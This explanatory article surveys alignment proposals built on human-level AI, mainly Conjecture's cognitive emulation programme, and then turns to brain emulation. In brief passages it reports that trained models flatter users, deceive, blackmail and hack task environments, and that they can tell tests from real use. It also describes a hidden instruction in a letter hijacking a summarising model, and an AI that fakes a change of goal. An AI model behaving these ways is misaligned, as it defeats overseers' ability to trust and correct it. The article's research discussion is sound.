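# Alignment proposals that rely on human-level AI: cognitive emulation and related schemes

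## What "human-level" means and what these proposals share

Under some proposals for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe, developers would first build systems of roughly human ability, hold them at that level, and use them for the work that has to come before anything stronger, especially research on how to make stronger systems safe. The clearest example is cognitive emulation, a plan to build AI that reasons as people do, which the AI company Conjecture set out in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). Other proposals involve copying people, combining many human-sized steps of work, or training an ordinary AI model as a safety researcher.

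Supporters of all these schemes hope to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes a superintelligence that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time.

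### The alignment problem

Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to act on the values and intentions it should. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad divide this task into a normative problem of choosing the values and a technical problem of making sure the system acts on them. Proposals that rely on human-level AI deal almost entirely with the technical problem.

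That problem is hard because of how developers make today's systems. A language model is a large neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the model makes a mistake. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model learns its internal patterns from the data rather than having a programmer write them. Developers then refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Many recent models also write out a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning before the answer, which helps them with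 harder problems.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, calls this process closer to growing something than to building it. Interpretability research tries to work out which computations inside the trained network produce which behaviour. If it succeeded completely, a developer could check a model's goals instead of guessing them from its behaviour. So far it gives only a partial view.

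Amodei lists behaviours that training has already produced, including flattery of users, deception, blackmail, and cheating by hacking a task's software environment. He rejects the old argument that training will inevitably make a powerful system seek power, which he thinks is a vague story about incentives mistaken for a proof. His more modest worry is that models pick up odd behaviours for many reasons, that some of these will be persistent and some destructive, and that the combination could be catastrophic in a very capable system and might stay hidden during testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes a clean test result weaker evidence than before.

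A supervisor can check a system's work in ordinary ways if a person can follow it. She can read the proof, run the code, ask what a step is for, and reject a bad answer. She will miss things, and a human-level system could still deceive her, as people deceive each other, but the work is of a kind and size that people know how to check.

Most of this would not hold for a superintelligence. It might produce as much work on one problem as an entire research field, far more than any supervisor could read. Conitzer, in *Ant aligned humans*, points out that it would probably also have options that people could not have imagined, and that nobody can give direct examples of these for the same reason. He asks the reader to imagine ants trying to align human beings with the interests of ants. Ants writing rules for people would not think to prohibit pesticides or motorways, because they would have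 no concept of either.

Another problem is choosing whom to trust. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* revisits an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old has to pick an adult to run a business. The child can interview the candidates but cannot easily tell the honest and competent one from the one who has worked out what an eight-year-old likes to hear.

In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz borrows Adam Shimi's description of alignment as the problem of dealing with effects on the world that are of unknown size and that nobody can interrupt. This framing helps explain the appeal of human-level systems. If there are good grounds for saying what a system cannot do, and people can stop it while it works, then much of the problem goes away without anyone having solved it in full.

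### Four meanings of "human-level"

Whether those grounds exist depends on what "human-level" means. The phrase covers at least four different things: a system's ability on a task, how even its ability is across tasks, its speed and number of copies, and the kind of reasoning it uses. A system can match people in any one of these and differ greatly from them in the others.

Whether a system's ability on a task counts as human-level depends on which people it is compared with. Genewein and colleagues use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult as their standard. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education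 and reporting what share of them a system beats. Google DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI" scheme, as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises it, has separate levels for the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and another for systems that outperform all humans.

The median adult cannot do alignment research, so a plan that relies on human-level AI to do it needs a higher standard for "human-level" than the median. The sensible standard is a skilled person. Human-level AI then means a system that is about as capable at most intellectual tasks as someone skilled at them, with speed and number of copies stated separately.

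*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a more sweeping objection, that "human-level intelligence" defines nothing because there is no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way of combining abilities into one measure, and no fixed limit on time and computing power for the comparison. People are also not general problem-solvers in any formal sense, since they fail at large sums that are trivial for a machine. This seems right as a point about mathematical definitions, but it is less damaging to a safety plan, which can specify the tasks, the people used for comparison, and the limits on time and computing power. If a developer promises to stay at human level without specifying any of these, outsiders cannot check the promise.

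How even a system's abilities are is a separate question, because AI systems have a different profile of strengths from people, which researchers call "jagged". Hendrycks and colleagues divided human cognition into ten components worth ten points each and scored GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025. It received all ten points for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Its total was 57 out of 100, which doesn't describe either ability very well. An overall score has the same problem for any system with a jagged profile.

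Genewein and colleagues expect the first system that reaches the human median on most tasks to be superhuman on many others, because current models already are. Someone who waits for the weakest abilities to reach human level will therefore also get abilities well past it. If those include breaking into computers or persuading people, then calling the system human-level on average doesn't show that it is safe.

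Mateusz would exploit the unevenness of AI abilities by looking for a "Goldilocks zone" of systems that are strong in the abilities a task needs and weak in the ones that would make them dangerous. One of his examples is a laboratory assistant that reads the literature and designs tests of candidate drugs, but has little grasp of human psychology and could not copy itself onto another machine. Such a system might be far better than a person at chemistry, so any safety would come from the pattern of its abilities rather than their average.

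Human-level AI would differ most from people in its speed and the number of copies that could run at once. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow equipment or software might limit them. He is describing models smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, but the same point applies to less capable ones. A million copies of a merely competent researcher, each working at ten times human speed, would do ten million person-days of work every day, or more than 27,000 person-years. Not all research can be divided up this way, but enough of it can to make the total important.

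Copies of a program also differ from a million newly hired people. Genewein and colleagues note that a program can be duplicated with everything in its memory, and that identical copies can pool what they learn directly instead of explaining it to each other. They allow that a superintelligence could consist of millions of instances working in parallel, and they list large collectives of AI systems as a possible pathway to it. So a developer might keep each copy at human level and still approach superintelligence by running more of them.

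Falling prices would make this easier every year. By the same report's conservative estimate, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. If that continued for six years, the same budget would pay to run about four thousand times as many copies of an unchanged system.

Most tests leave out the kind of reasoning a system uses, sometimes on purpose. Burnell and colleagues say that their framework measures what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. That is reasonable for tracking progress, but a system could score at the human median on all ten of the framework's faculties by methods no person has ever used. A human-like AI is one that reaches its answers by steps a person would use, whatever its level of ability. A program that reasoned like a six-year-old would be human-like but not human-level in the sense that matters for research.

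An AI can match human performance at a task without reasoning about it as a human does. A well-known neural network learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks out bricks with a bouncing ball, at what its developers reported as human level. *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* (2019) recounts that the network's play got dramatically worse when researchers made small changes to the picture, even just altering the brightness. Such changes do not bother people at all, so whatever the network had learned about the game was not what a human player learns.

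None of the four determines how a system will behave. Burnell and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensities, or tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks. Two equally capable people can have completely different propensities, and there is no reason two AI systems could not.

### The plan in four steps

The proposals differ a great deal in method, but they share an order of work:

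1. Build a system of about human ability.
2. Keep it there, so that neither further training nor extra copies nor changes it makes to itself carry it into territory where people can no longer supervise it.
3. Put it to work on problems that people are solving too slowly, alignment first among them.
4. Use the results to reach a safe position before anyone builds a superintelligence.

The goal of Conjecture's last step is to end the "acute risk period" before anyone deploys the first AGI. Conjecture uses "AGI" to mean the unbounded and dangerous kind of system it wants to avoid, while Genewein and colleagues use it to mean a system at the human median.

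The definition of a safe position is less settled than the rest of the plan. The most ambitious is a method of alignment that still works on a superintelligence, but there are more modest ones. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* lists three abilities that AI labour, or better human labour, might improve: developing new levels of AI safely, judging how much risk a given development carries, and holding development back when safety requires it. On that view, human-level systems could be useful by producing better tests or making a pause easier to enforce, even if a full theory of alignment never arrived. The essay also treats automated alignment research and whole brain emulation as milestones, so reaching the first step of the plan would already have some value.

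There are four main routes to such a system, and they lean on different meanings of "human-level".

Cognitive emulation depends on the kind of reasoning the system uses. Its developers would reproduce human thinking with parts they understand, and use that understanding to say what the system cannot do.

A second route is to copy people. Whole brain emulation would do this with a program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to act as that person would. Imitation learning trains a system to do what a human demonstrator would do in the same situation. Proponents hope to copy the person's character along with their ability, though *Alignment as uploading with more steps* warns that an emulation would tend to drift from its original over time.

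Decomposition splits a hard task into steps small enough for a person, or a human-level model, to do and check. Only the steps have to stay within human ability. The combined system may be much more capable than any one person, and supporters of decomposition intend it to be.

The last route is to take a language model built by the usual methods and train it as an automated alignment researcher, a system that does a human researcher's work on making AI safe. The system needs human-level ability at this work, but it doesn't have to reason like a human.

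### Where supporters and critics part

The debate over these proposals centers on four questions. One is whether developers can keep a system at human level, since its ability, speed and number of copies can each increase independently.

Another question is whether human-like reasoning brings human-like safety. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes the worry that present training methods produce a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high scores, and that these drives lead to catastrophe once the system is powerful enough or meets situations unlike its training. It finds this less alarming at intermediate levels of ability. A human-level system might be safe because its drives resemble ours, or only because it is too weak to do much harm with drives unlike ours, and evidence for one explanation is not evidence for the other.

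People, including writers who favour limited systems, also disagree about whether such systems can produce trustworthy alignment work. Mateusz's proposal excludes automating alignment research as a whole, because he thinks the field is poorly understood and mistakes could do very great harm. He would hand over only the parts that people can reliably oversee or verify.

Conjecture grants that its route is slower than the usual one, and it remains unclear whether any developer would choose it. One that did would face an alignment tax that its competitors avoided. An alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance of a safer system compared with the less safe alternative.

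## Cognitive emulation: building AI that reasons as people do

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, a London company, in March 2022 to work on what its *Our Story* calls the control problem of advanced AI. In February 2023 the company announced cognitive emulation (CoEm) as its main line of safety research. It published five design principles and some of the thinking behind them, but withheld most of the technical detail on the grounds that other developers were racing to build the most powerful and general AI they could.

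### Why build a bounded system?

The case for the proposal begins with how little developers know about the models they train. They can predict fairly well how a language model's average error will fall as they add data and computing power, but they can't infer from this which abilities the model will gain. Long after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, people were still finding new uses for it, and failures that nobody could explain. A developer who keeps training larger models could therefore go from a harmless one to a dangerous one without noticing.

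Conjecture would avoid this by building only bounded systems, whose limits people have good reason to rely on. It considers this far simpler than building an AGI with the right goals, and a useful step towards fully solving alignment.

Conjecture chose human ability as the bound because people have so much experience of it. It claims that societies know roughly when human thinking works acceptably and how bad the results are when it fails. Fraud laws, for instance, are based on the assumption that a fraudster can tell only so many lies in a day. An AI with human limits could fit into institutions like these, although the writer Wei Dai objected that people have not learned to build safe institutions even out of humans. Conjecture does not claim that humans are inherently aligned, or that a human mind would hold up under 100,000 years of improving itself.

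A CoEm should be human-like as well as limited in ability. Conjecture wants systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, searched through enormous numbers of positions. A person looks at a handful of moves, notices that a knight has no safe square, and plans to trap it. A program that used Deep Blue's method to play at club strength would be human-level at chess without being human-like, and no one could tell from its rating how much stronger it would get on a faster computer. If a program played by noticing and planning, a coach could follow its reasons and correct them, and most of its mistakes would be ones that people already make.

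But people can't explain much of their own chess. An amateur player rated around 1400 replied to Conjecture's post that grandmasters and beginners look about equally far ahead. In this player's experience, people improve by developing an opaque sense of which moves look good through puzzles and games, and no one can pass that sense on in words. The player thought AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, worked the same way, with neural networks for intuition and a simple search on top.

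If that is right, a program that was good at chess for human reasons would have an unexplained network at its core. Conjecture partly concedes this, since it counts much of human intuition, along with most of modern machine learning, as "Magic", its word for computation that works without anyone knowing how. Some steps would then have no reason that anyone could write down, but the chess slogan can still mean that the unexplained parts are small, that developers know where they are, and that steps a person can follow connect them. This is a weaker claim than the slogan suggests, but no one can make even this claim about a large language model.

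### The five principles

The first principle is that the emulation should be logical rather than physical. In computing, an emulator is a program that makes one machine behave like another. For example, an emulator for an old games console runs the console's games without simulating its circuits. Conjecture similarly wants to reproduce the steps of a person's thought without simulating the neurons. A given step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code.

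A step's output must be what a human mind would logically produce, and the step must not "leak", meaning that nothing unaccounted for happens in the background. Suppose a language model summarises a letter as one step of a larger program. The step would leak if the model also obeyed an instruction that someone had hidden in the letter. A programmer who thought of it as "the summarising step" would be wrong about what it does.

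Conjecture's second principle is to minimise Magic and keep track of what remains. The company compares this with Rust, a programming language whose compiler normally rejects code that might misuse the computer's memory. Programmers sometimes need such code, and Rust allows it if they mark it with the keyword "unsafe". When a memory fault turns up later, they know where to start looking. Conjecture wants developers to mark Magic just as explicitly, so that anyone reading the system can see which parts nobody understands and why they are there.

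The comparison is a good one, and it also shows a limit of the principle. How much a labelled part can do matters more than whether it has a label. A mistake inside an "unsafe" passage can corrupt the rest of a Rust program, so the keyword shows where the danger is but doesn't reduce it. Similarly, a developer could label one huge language model as Magic, surround it with tidy code, and still have a system whose abilities nobody could bound.

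The next principle is to use that understanding to predict, track and bound the system's capabilities. A developer who knows what each part contributes should be able to say what the whole system can do before switching it on, and should notice if a change would take it past human ability. Some readers doubted that understanding a system's present abilities would reveal its future ones.

Conjecture's fourth principle is "exploiting the human regime". Under it, if CoEms replace the people in any scheme that involves people, the scheme should keep working without any drastic change in behaviour. Conjecture calls this a litmus test for whether a developer is building CoEms or only a slightly fancier unaligned AGI.

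The test would be hard to pass. In a bank that requires two clerks to approve every large payment, a CoEm replacing either clerk would have to check what a clerk checks, refuse what a clerk refuses, and miss roughly what clerks miss. Even then, the safeguard could fail if CoEms replaced both clerks, because two copies of one system would tend to miss the same things and the second approval would add almost nothing. Two clerks protect the bank partly because they are different people, so a developer who wanted to pass the test would have to reproduce some of the variation between people as well as one clerk's reasoning.

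The last principle is retargetability, meaning that people can point a CoEm at many different tasks. Conjecture observes that humans are roughly, and only sometimes, corrigible (willing to accept correction, redirection and shutdown by the people responsible). People also take on varied goals: speedrunners put huge effort into finishing a video game a few seconds faster, scientists investigate whatever question they have taken up, and employees do many kinds of work for pay. Conjecture expects the same flexibility to come fairly naturally with human-like reasoning. It also expects to leave out most emotions, values and desires, which it regards as largely incidental to the reasoning.

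This is hard to reconcile with the argument from familiarity. Conjecture notes that laws assume people have emotional and cultural limits and an instinct for self-preservation, as well as limited abilities. A clerk may refuse to take part in a fraud because she fears prison or would be ashamed to face her colleagues. A CoEm without those feelings could reason about the accounts exactly as she does and still approve the payment. Conjecture would have to decide which human motives to keep, and its 2023 proposal left that open.

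### From principles to a design

Five months later, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) gave a first sketch of an actual system. The system replaces a single powerful model with a library of "macros", each of which automates one human-sized piece of work. Specially trained models support the macros, language models are used only sparingly, and a person stays in the loop. The wider system should be able to build a reliable submodule for any task that a human could do.

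In the same document, Conjecture rules out relying on ever-larger models, autonomous agents, swarms of agents, or big black boxes. It also rules out training a network to decide a system's behaviour from start to finish. Conjecture accepts gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's connections, as a way of learning about the world. But it objects to letting gradient descent determine what the system does, because the system's goals would then come from a process that nobody understands.

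If all this worked, developers would see a system's abilities clearly while they built it. Users would have guarantees about what it would do and why, and could read and edit its steps. Conjecture said the main risk would then be misuse rather than misalignment. It had warned in February that a malicious or negligent user could still wreck everything.

The replacement test calls for a system that could stand in for a bank clerk, who acts on her own judgement. The July design falls far short of this because it is a library of macros that run only when a person starts them. That makes it less ambitious than the February design, and probably safer.

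### The roadmap of December 2024

*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) gave the fullest account of how Conjecture hoped to reach a CoEm. The essay, which also appeared as Conjecture's *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, treats AI safety as a software engineering problem. Leahy and Alfour argue that people want "cognitive software" from AI, meaning the sort of instructions that someone could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern but that ordinary code cannot carry out.

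Engineers make ordinary software reliable by testing its parts separately. Conjecture retells an anecdote about the database company Oracle, whose main product is so tangled that changing one line means running millions of tests over several days. Conjecture thinks the problem is worse for AI. Oracle's engineers can write a test for a single part or unusual case, but neural network developers can only test the whole network on a set of tasks, and a change that fixes one result often spoils another for no apparent reason.

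Gains in AI ability also no longer depend on understanding how the systems work. In most fields, engineers who build far beyond what they understand soon find that things break, so they have to learn more before they can build more. AI developers can make a more capable model by adding data and computing power, even if they understand it less than the previous one. The roadmap's five phases are meant to make gains in ability depend on understanding again.

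The first phase is infrastructure. Conjecture found that its researchers lost more time to managing databases, user accounts and servers than to a shortage of ideas, so it built a platform called Tactics to handle these chores. A user writes a "tactic", which can be as short as one line asking a language model to name a random fluffy mammal, and the platform turns it into a service that other programs can call. This makes it quicker to write and deploy small programs that call a language model, but it doesn't in itself make AI safer.

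Phase two is a programming language for such programs. Conjecture's early version, CTAC (short for Cognitive TACtics), is about halfway between ordinary code and a written prompt. It is modeled on Ltac, a language for guiding Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Ltac's "try" command attempts a step in a proof and, if the step fails, restores everything to how it was before. Most languages need a lot of awkward code to do this, because the programmer has to keep track of the whole program's state.

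Conjecture wanted similar commands for work with AI. One might pause a program whenever its recent steps looked wrong and wait for a person to check them. Two other possible commands were "reflect", which would have the system examine and comment on what it had just done, and "reify", which would turn a record of past steps into a reusable tactic. In 2024, Conjecture described CTAC as an early proof of concept, far from complete.

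Conjecture's remaining phases expand the system in two ways. The third phase, horizontal scaling, adds more tasks of about the same difficulty. The fourth, vertical scaling, makes the system's parts capable of harder work.

### Voyager and its library of skills

Conjecture's main example of horizontal scaling is Voyager, a system that other researchers built to play the video game Minecraft. Voyager uses a series of prompts to have GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, write short JavaScript programs that act in the game, so GPT-4 never controls the game directly.

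Each program is a named "skill". When asked to mine coal, the model writes a skill called mineCoalOre, which finds and digs out coal ore. Another skill, craftChest, makes a storage chest. Programs for harder tasks can call existing skills, so the model doesn't have to work everything out again. Voyager gains abilities this way without any change to GPT-4.

Conjecture calls this a "crystalline learning system", because what the system learns ends up in separate pieces of code instead of being spread across a network's connections. A programmer can read, correct or delete the code for mineCoalOre, whereas an ordinary neural network would store the same skill in millions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. People could also write some of the skills themselves.

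The company then imagined the same design controlling the keyboard and mouse of an ordinary computer. It admits that such a system would be quite unsafe by default, because nothing would limit what it might learn or do. But the skills would still be readable programs, and a person could step in before, during or after a skill runs. In the Minecraft case, a reviewer could read a new mining skill, pause it if the character starts digging towards lava, or study the record of its actions to find out what went wrong. With care, AI tools could take over some of this reviewing.

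Voyager's library shows why this would not be easy. Alongside sensible skills, Conjecture found ones with names like catchFiveFishSafely, mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe and mineFiveCoalOresV2. A good programmer would write one mining skill that takes the ore, tool and amount as inputs. Voyager wrote separate programs with those details fixed, and the "V2" suggests that it wrote at least one twice. With five ores, four tools and ten amounts, this approach could produce 200 programs instead of one.

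This untidiness undermines the design's main advantage. A person can check one short program, but hardly anyone can check thousands of near-copies that call each other, especially when correcting one leaves the same fault in the rest. Skills may also depend on unwritten assumptions. For example, if a skill works only when the previous one leaves the character holding a pickaxe, a small change to the earlier skill can break the later one.

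Conjecture regards keeping such a library in order as the central problem of phase three. Most of its proposed remedies come from existing software engineering, including stricter type systems, which catch certain errors before a program runs, and measures of complexity, such as the number of separate routes through a piece of code. The company said it had also built some debugging tools, including programs that examine a network's internal activity to help explain a bad answer, but that these were not ready for release.

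Even if Voyager's code were tidier, its skill library would show only what it has learned so far. GPT-4 determines what it can learn next, so someone who has read every skill still can't put a firm limit on what the system might write later. Voyager is therefore good evidence that an AI can store new abilities in a form that people can read, but much weaker evidence that developers can limit what a system can do when it contains a powerful language model.

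### Empty language models and the final phase

Vertical scaling is Conjecture's attempt to deal with the model itself. Some abilities don't fit well into short programs, such as quick responses, a feel for style, or built-in factual knowledge. Developers usually add such abilities by training the model on more data and checking whether its scores improve, but then they don't know what else it learned.

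Conjecture would replace this with deliberate teaching. A developer would add one piece of knowledge, check whether the model had learned it and how it had combined with everything else, and undo the change if the result was not what they intended. Existing models are a poor starting point because they already contain a vast amount of uncatalogued knowledge. The company therefore imagined an "empty language model" that has learned patterns but no facts. Developers would add only the facts that a given job requires.

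Developers would keep two kinds of record. The first, which Conjecture calls provenance, covers what information went into the model. The second, cognitive provenance, covers what general lessons the model drew from that information. If both records were complete, they would give developers grounds for considering the system bounded. Conjecture gives the example of a model that learns human psychology from the comments programmers leave in their code. A developer who could show that a coding assistant had never learned any psychology would have good reason to believe that it could not manipulate its users.

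All this depends on separating patterns from facts, and it is not clear that anyone can. "Paris is in France" is a fact. The statement that capital cities lie inside their own countries looks more like a pattern, but it is also a fact about the world. A model that had learned enough such patterns could infer many facts that nobody had taught it. A pattern-only model good enough to follow complicated instructions might already have learned a fair amount about the people who give them.

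Conjecture called this work highly speculative and said it could not afford to build a true empty language model. It turned instead to adjusting existing models, aiming to teach one a set of facts or rules and predict how it would generalise from them. It reported significant progress without giving results. One reader of the roadmap described a related experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, in which they used only Michael Jordan's name and almost got the model to forget who he was. Making a model forget one person is still far from knowing everything it contains.

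The fifth phase is cognitive emulation itself, in which developers write programs that solve problems the way people do. Conjecture gives the example of mathematics, where much of a mathematician's skill consists of tricks for finding proofs. Colleagues mostly pass these tricks on in conversation. A few have become standard textbook methods, such as forcing, which can show that certain statements do not follow from the usual axioms of set theory. Conjecture would consider it a major milestone to capture the informal tricks in a form that programs could reuse. Experts would teach the system through repeated exchanges and come to understand their own methods better by doing so.

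Conjecture gave less detail about this phase than about any of the others. It said that it had a lot to say about what human cognition is and how to achieve it, but postponed that discussion. Yet this phase is what makes cognitive emulation more than good engineering practice. Any company that builds products on language models would benefit from easier deployment, a better programming language and a tidy library of skills, but all three could succeed without establishing whether a system that reasons as people do is possible or safe.

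### Objections to the research programme

Readers had complained about missing detail from the beginning. One wrote under the 2023 post that it "sounds like a wish to me, not like a research agenda", adding that if people could simply make human-like systems without Magic, not much of the alignment problem would be left. Another called the proposal a set of desired properties with no account of how to achieve them. A third asked for one concrete line of research and expected the difficulties of alignment to reappear as soon as Conjecture named one.

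Three readers who had spent a few hours discussing the proposal published a longer list of questions in March 2023. *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* asks for an example of an experiment that would belong to the programme, and for past work that shows how to build powerful systems people can understand. They thought that minimising Magic was central to the proposal and that Conjecture had hardly explained it. They also asked why a system made of many parts should be human-like at all. Someone replying on Conjecture's behalf promised a follow-up post within a couple of weeks. A later commenter asked whether it was still coming and got no answer in the thread.

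The promised post does not seem to have appeared, but Conjecture's later writing deals with some of the questions. The July introduction and the roadmap together describe the building blocks as small programs, purpose-trained models and a person in charge. The roadmap's examples of powerful systems that people understand are the Unix approach of combining simple tools, the relational model behind most databases, and programming languages with strong type systems. These are engineering successes, but none does the kind of thinking that Conjecture wants to emulate. Conjecture comes closest to an experiment with its plan to teach a model some facts and predict how it will generalise, which other researchers could test if Conjecture published its method. Conjecture has still not explained why the resulting system would be human-like.

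The request for experiments matters because a modular design does not guarantee any of the properties that Conjecture wants. Another reader of the 2023 post argued that a system made of several parts is not automatically easier to understand or redirect than a single network. Builders have to show that their particular system is. Voyager supports this argument, since it is about as modular as an AI can be and its library still became disorganized.

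Another objection, raised by one commenter, is that cognitive emulation looks like the hand-built AI that researchers pursued for decades with little success before turning to deep learning. Conjecture itself made a similar comparison when it admitted that its approach was slower. Deep Blue took a great deal of specialised human work, and AlphaZero, with a simpler design, plays chess far better. This history counts strongly against writing out all of human thought as rules, but less against Conjecture's plan, which uses neural networks for the steps that rules handle badly. Voyager, which can play Minecraft, combines the two in this way, but such systems owe much of their ability to the network.

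Some readers thought it was too late for cognitive emulation. One of them, who had studied neuroscience, expected the work to take 10 to 15 years and ordinary AI to become catastrophically dangerous within about five. This reader estimated that finishing in two or three years would take hundreds or thousands of people and at least hundreds of millions of dollars, while Conjecture had a handful of people and perhaps a few million dollars. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because it treated cognitive emulation as a kind of brain-inspired AI and allowed for the difficulty of modelling brain circuits, which a purely logical emulation could skip. Even a much lower estimate, though, would exceed Conjecture's resources.

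Another commenter pointed to the sequencing of the human genome, where a second project started almost seven years after the first, used a different technology, and finished at about the same time. Latecomers can catch up if they have a faster method, but Conjecture says its own method is slower.

### Can people be retargeted?

The March 2023 questions also challenge the claim that human-like reasoning makes a system easy to retarget. For safety purposes, retargeting an AI means changing its goal so that it truly pursues the new one. An AI that pretends to have changed, then returns to its old goal once nobody controls it, has not been retargeted. People do not seem easy to retarget in this sense. *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* allows that a dictator may manage it with a citizen, or a very skilled persuader with a victim, but adds that even this is hard and often changes only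 the person's strategy. It then asks how anyone would retarget the goals of a neighbour as clever and powerful as themselves.

Conjecture's examples show a weaker kind of retargetability. An employee who moves from sales to accounts has a new task but probably wants the same things from life as before. She does the work because she is paid, and would stop if the wages stopped. A CoEm that was retargetable in only this way would do what people asked only as long as that suited its other goals, whatever those were. People accept this arrangement with employees because most employees have ordinary goals and limited power to act on bad ones.

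Conjecture's later design offers a better answer to the objection, although the company has not presented it as one. If the system is a library of programs that a person runs, giving it a new task means running a different program, so there is no change of goal for the system to resist. This works for the parts that are ordinary code. A language model inside one of those programs may still have tendencies of its own, so the objection is weaker but still applies, and its strength depends on how much of the thinking the model does.

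However, the more a CoEm resembles a spreadsheet, the less its safety depends on human-like motives, and the harder it is to claim that it is safe for the same reasons people are.

### What Conjecture has built since 2023

By the end of 2024, Conjecture had working versions of Tactics and CTAC and invited outsiders to try them. It said it had also done a fair amount of work on vertical scaling and cognitive emulation, but it described no CoEm that anyone could examine. The essay's tone put off at least one reader, who had admired the company for its attention to extinction risk but saw the essay as a rant against AI-generated art and useful coding tools.

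In August 2025, Conjecture's *Tactics* described the platform as "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation" and announced that the company was looking for new partners. The page offered businesses automation that they could review step by step, which is a sensible product but far from a general system with known limits.

In March 2026 Conjecture's leader, Connor Leahy, announced that the Conjecture chapter was drawing to a close and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. He had already been advising ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligence. His words could mean that the company was shutting down or only that he was leaving it. In June 2026 Conjecture's website still described cognitive emulation as a "vision" that the company was building on top of language models, and the newest article listed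 there was the roadmap from December 2024.

As of October 2026, Conjecture has not publicly demonstrated a CoEm. It has released a platform and an unfinished programming language, but it has not published an empty language model or a measured bound on what any of its systems can do. It also has not reported trying the test it set in 2023, which was to replace a person with a CoEm and see whether anything changes.

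## Copying people: brain emulation and imitation learning

Much of the difficulty in Conjecture's plan comes from requiring developers to understand human thinking before they reproduce it. They could skip that step by copying a whole person. If they chose someone whom people have good reason to trust, and the copying worked, the copy would have her goals, scruples and habits of thought. Nobody would need to know how these work, just as her colleagues don't need to understand her brain to work with her.

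This argument relies entirely on trusting the copying process. Someone who can't read Greek can still photocopy a Greek text accurately, and can check the photocopier on pages in a language she knows. Cognitive emulation, by contrast, requires the developer to understand the reasoning being emulated.

Conjecture's approach fails if too much of human thinking turns out to be Magic. Copying people avoids that problem, but the copy might lack something important, such as a person's reluctance to hurt others. Inspecting the copy wouldn't reveal the gap, so people would have to notice it in the copy's behaviour, possibly too late.

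Bereska and Gavves (2023), in *Taming Simulators*, treat cognitive emulation as a kind of brain emulation that reproduces a person's thinking without the biology. They suggest starting from language models because these already simulate some human thought. But they expect the result to have superhuman abilities and perhaps outcompete people, and they describe it as a potentially worthy successor to humanity. Conjecture wants to keep its systems within human limits to avoid this outcome.

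### How whole brain emulation would work

The standard account of how to copy a brain is *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford. It divides the work into scanning, reconstruction and simulation.

To scan a brain, technicians would preserve it, cut it into extremely thin slices, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Scanning a brain this way destroys it. The pictures need a resolution of a few billionths of a metre to show synapses, the junctions through which one nerve cell (neuron) signals to another.

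Software would then reconstruct the brain from the pictures by lining up the slices, following each neuron's branches from one slice to the next, and finding the synapses. It would also have to estimate from the pictures how strongly each synapse acts and how each neuron responds to signals.

Finally, a computer would run the reconstructed brain. At each small time step, it would calculate how every neuron responds to the signals that have just reached it, then pass the new signals on. The emulation would also need a simulated body and surroundings, because brains do not work normally without sensory input.

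To emulate a brain, developers need to know only the low-level facts about its parts and the rules by which those parts respond, not how the brain produces thoughts. Nobody yet knows how detailed the rules must be. A simple model of each neuron might be enough, or the emulation might have to track chemistry inside the cells.

So far, scientists have mapped the complete wiring only of very small brains. The figures in this table are approximate:

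| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system (1986) |
| Fruit fly larva | 3,000 | Whole brain (2023) |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain (2024) |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, containing 200,000 cells (2025) |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, containing 57,000 cells (2024) |

A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, and emulating it would take more than a wiring map. Scientists have had a wiring map of the worm C. elegans for forty years and still cannot reproduce all of the worm's behaviour on a computer. A map gives clues to the strength of each synapse, but it doesn't show how neurons change over minutes, hours and days as an animal learns.

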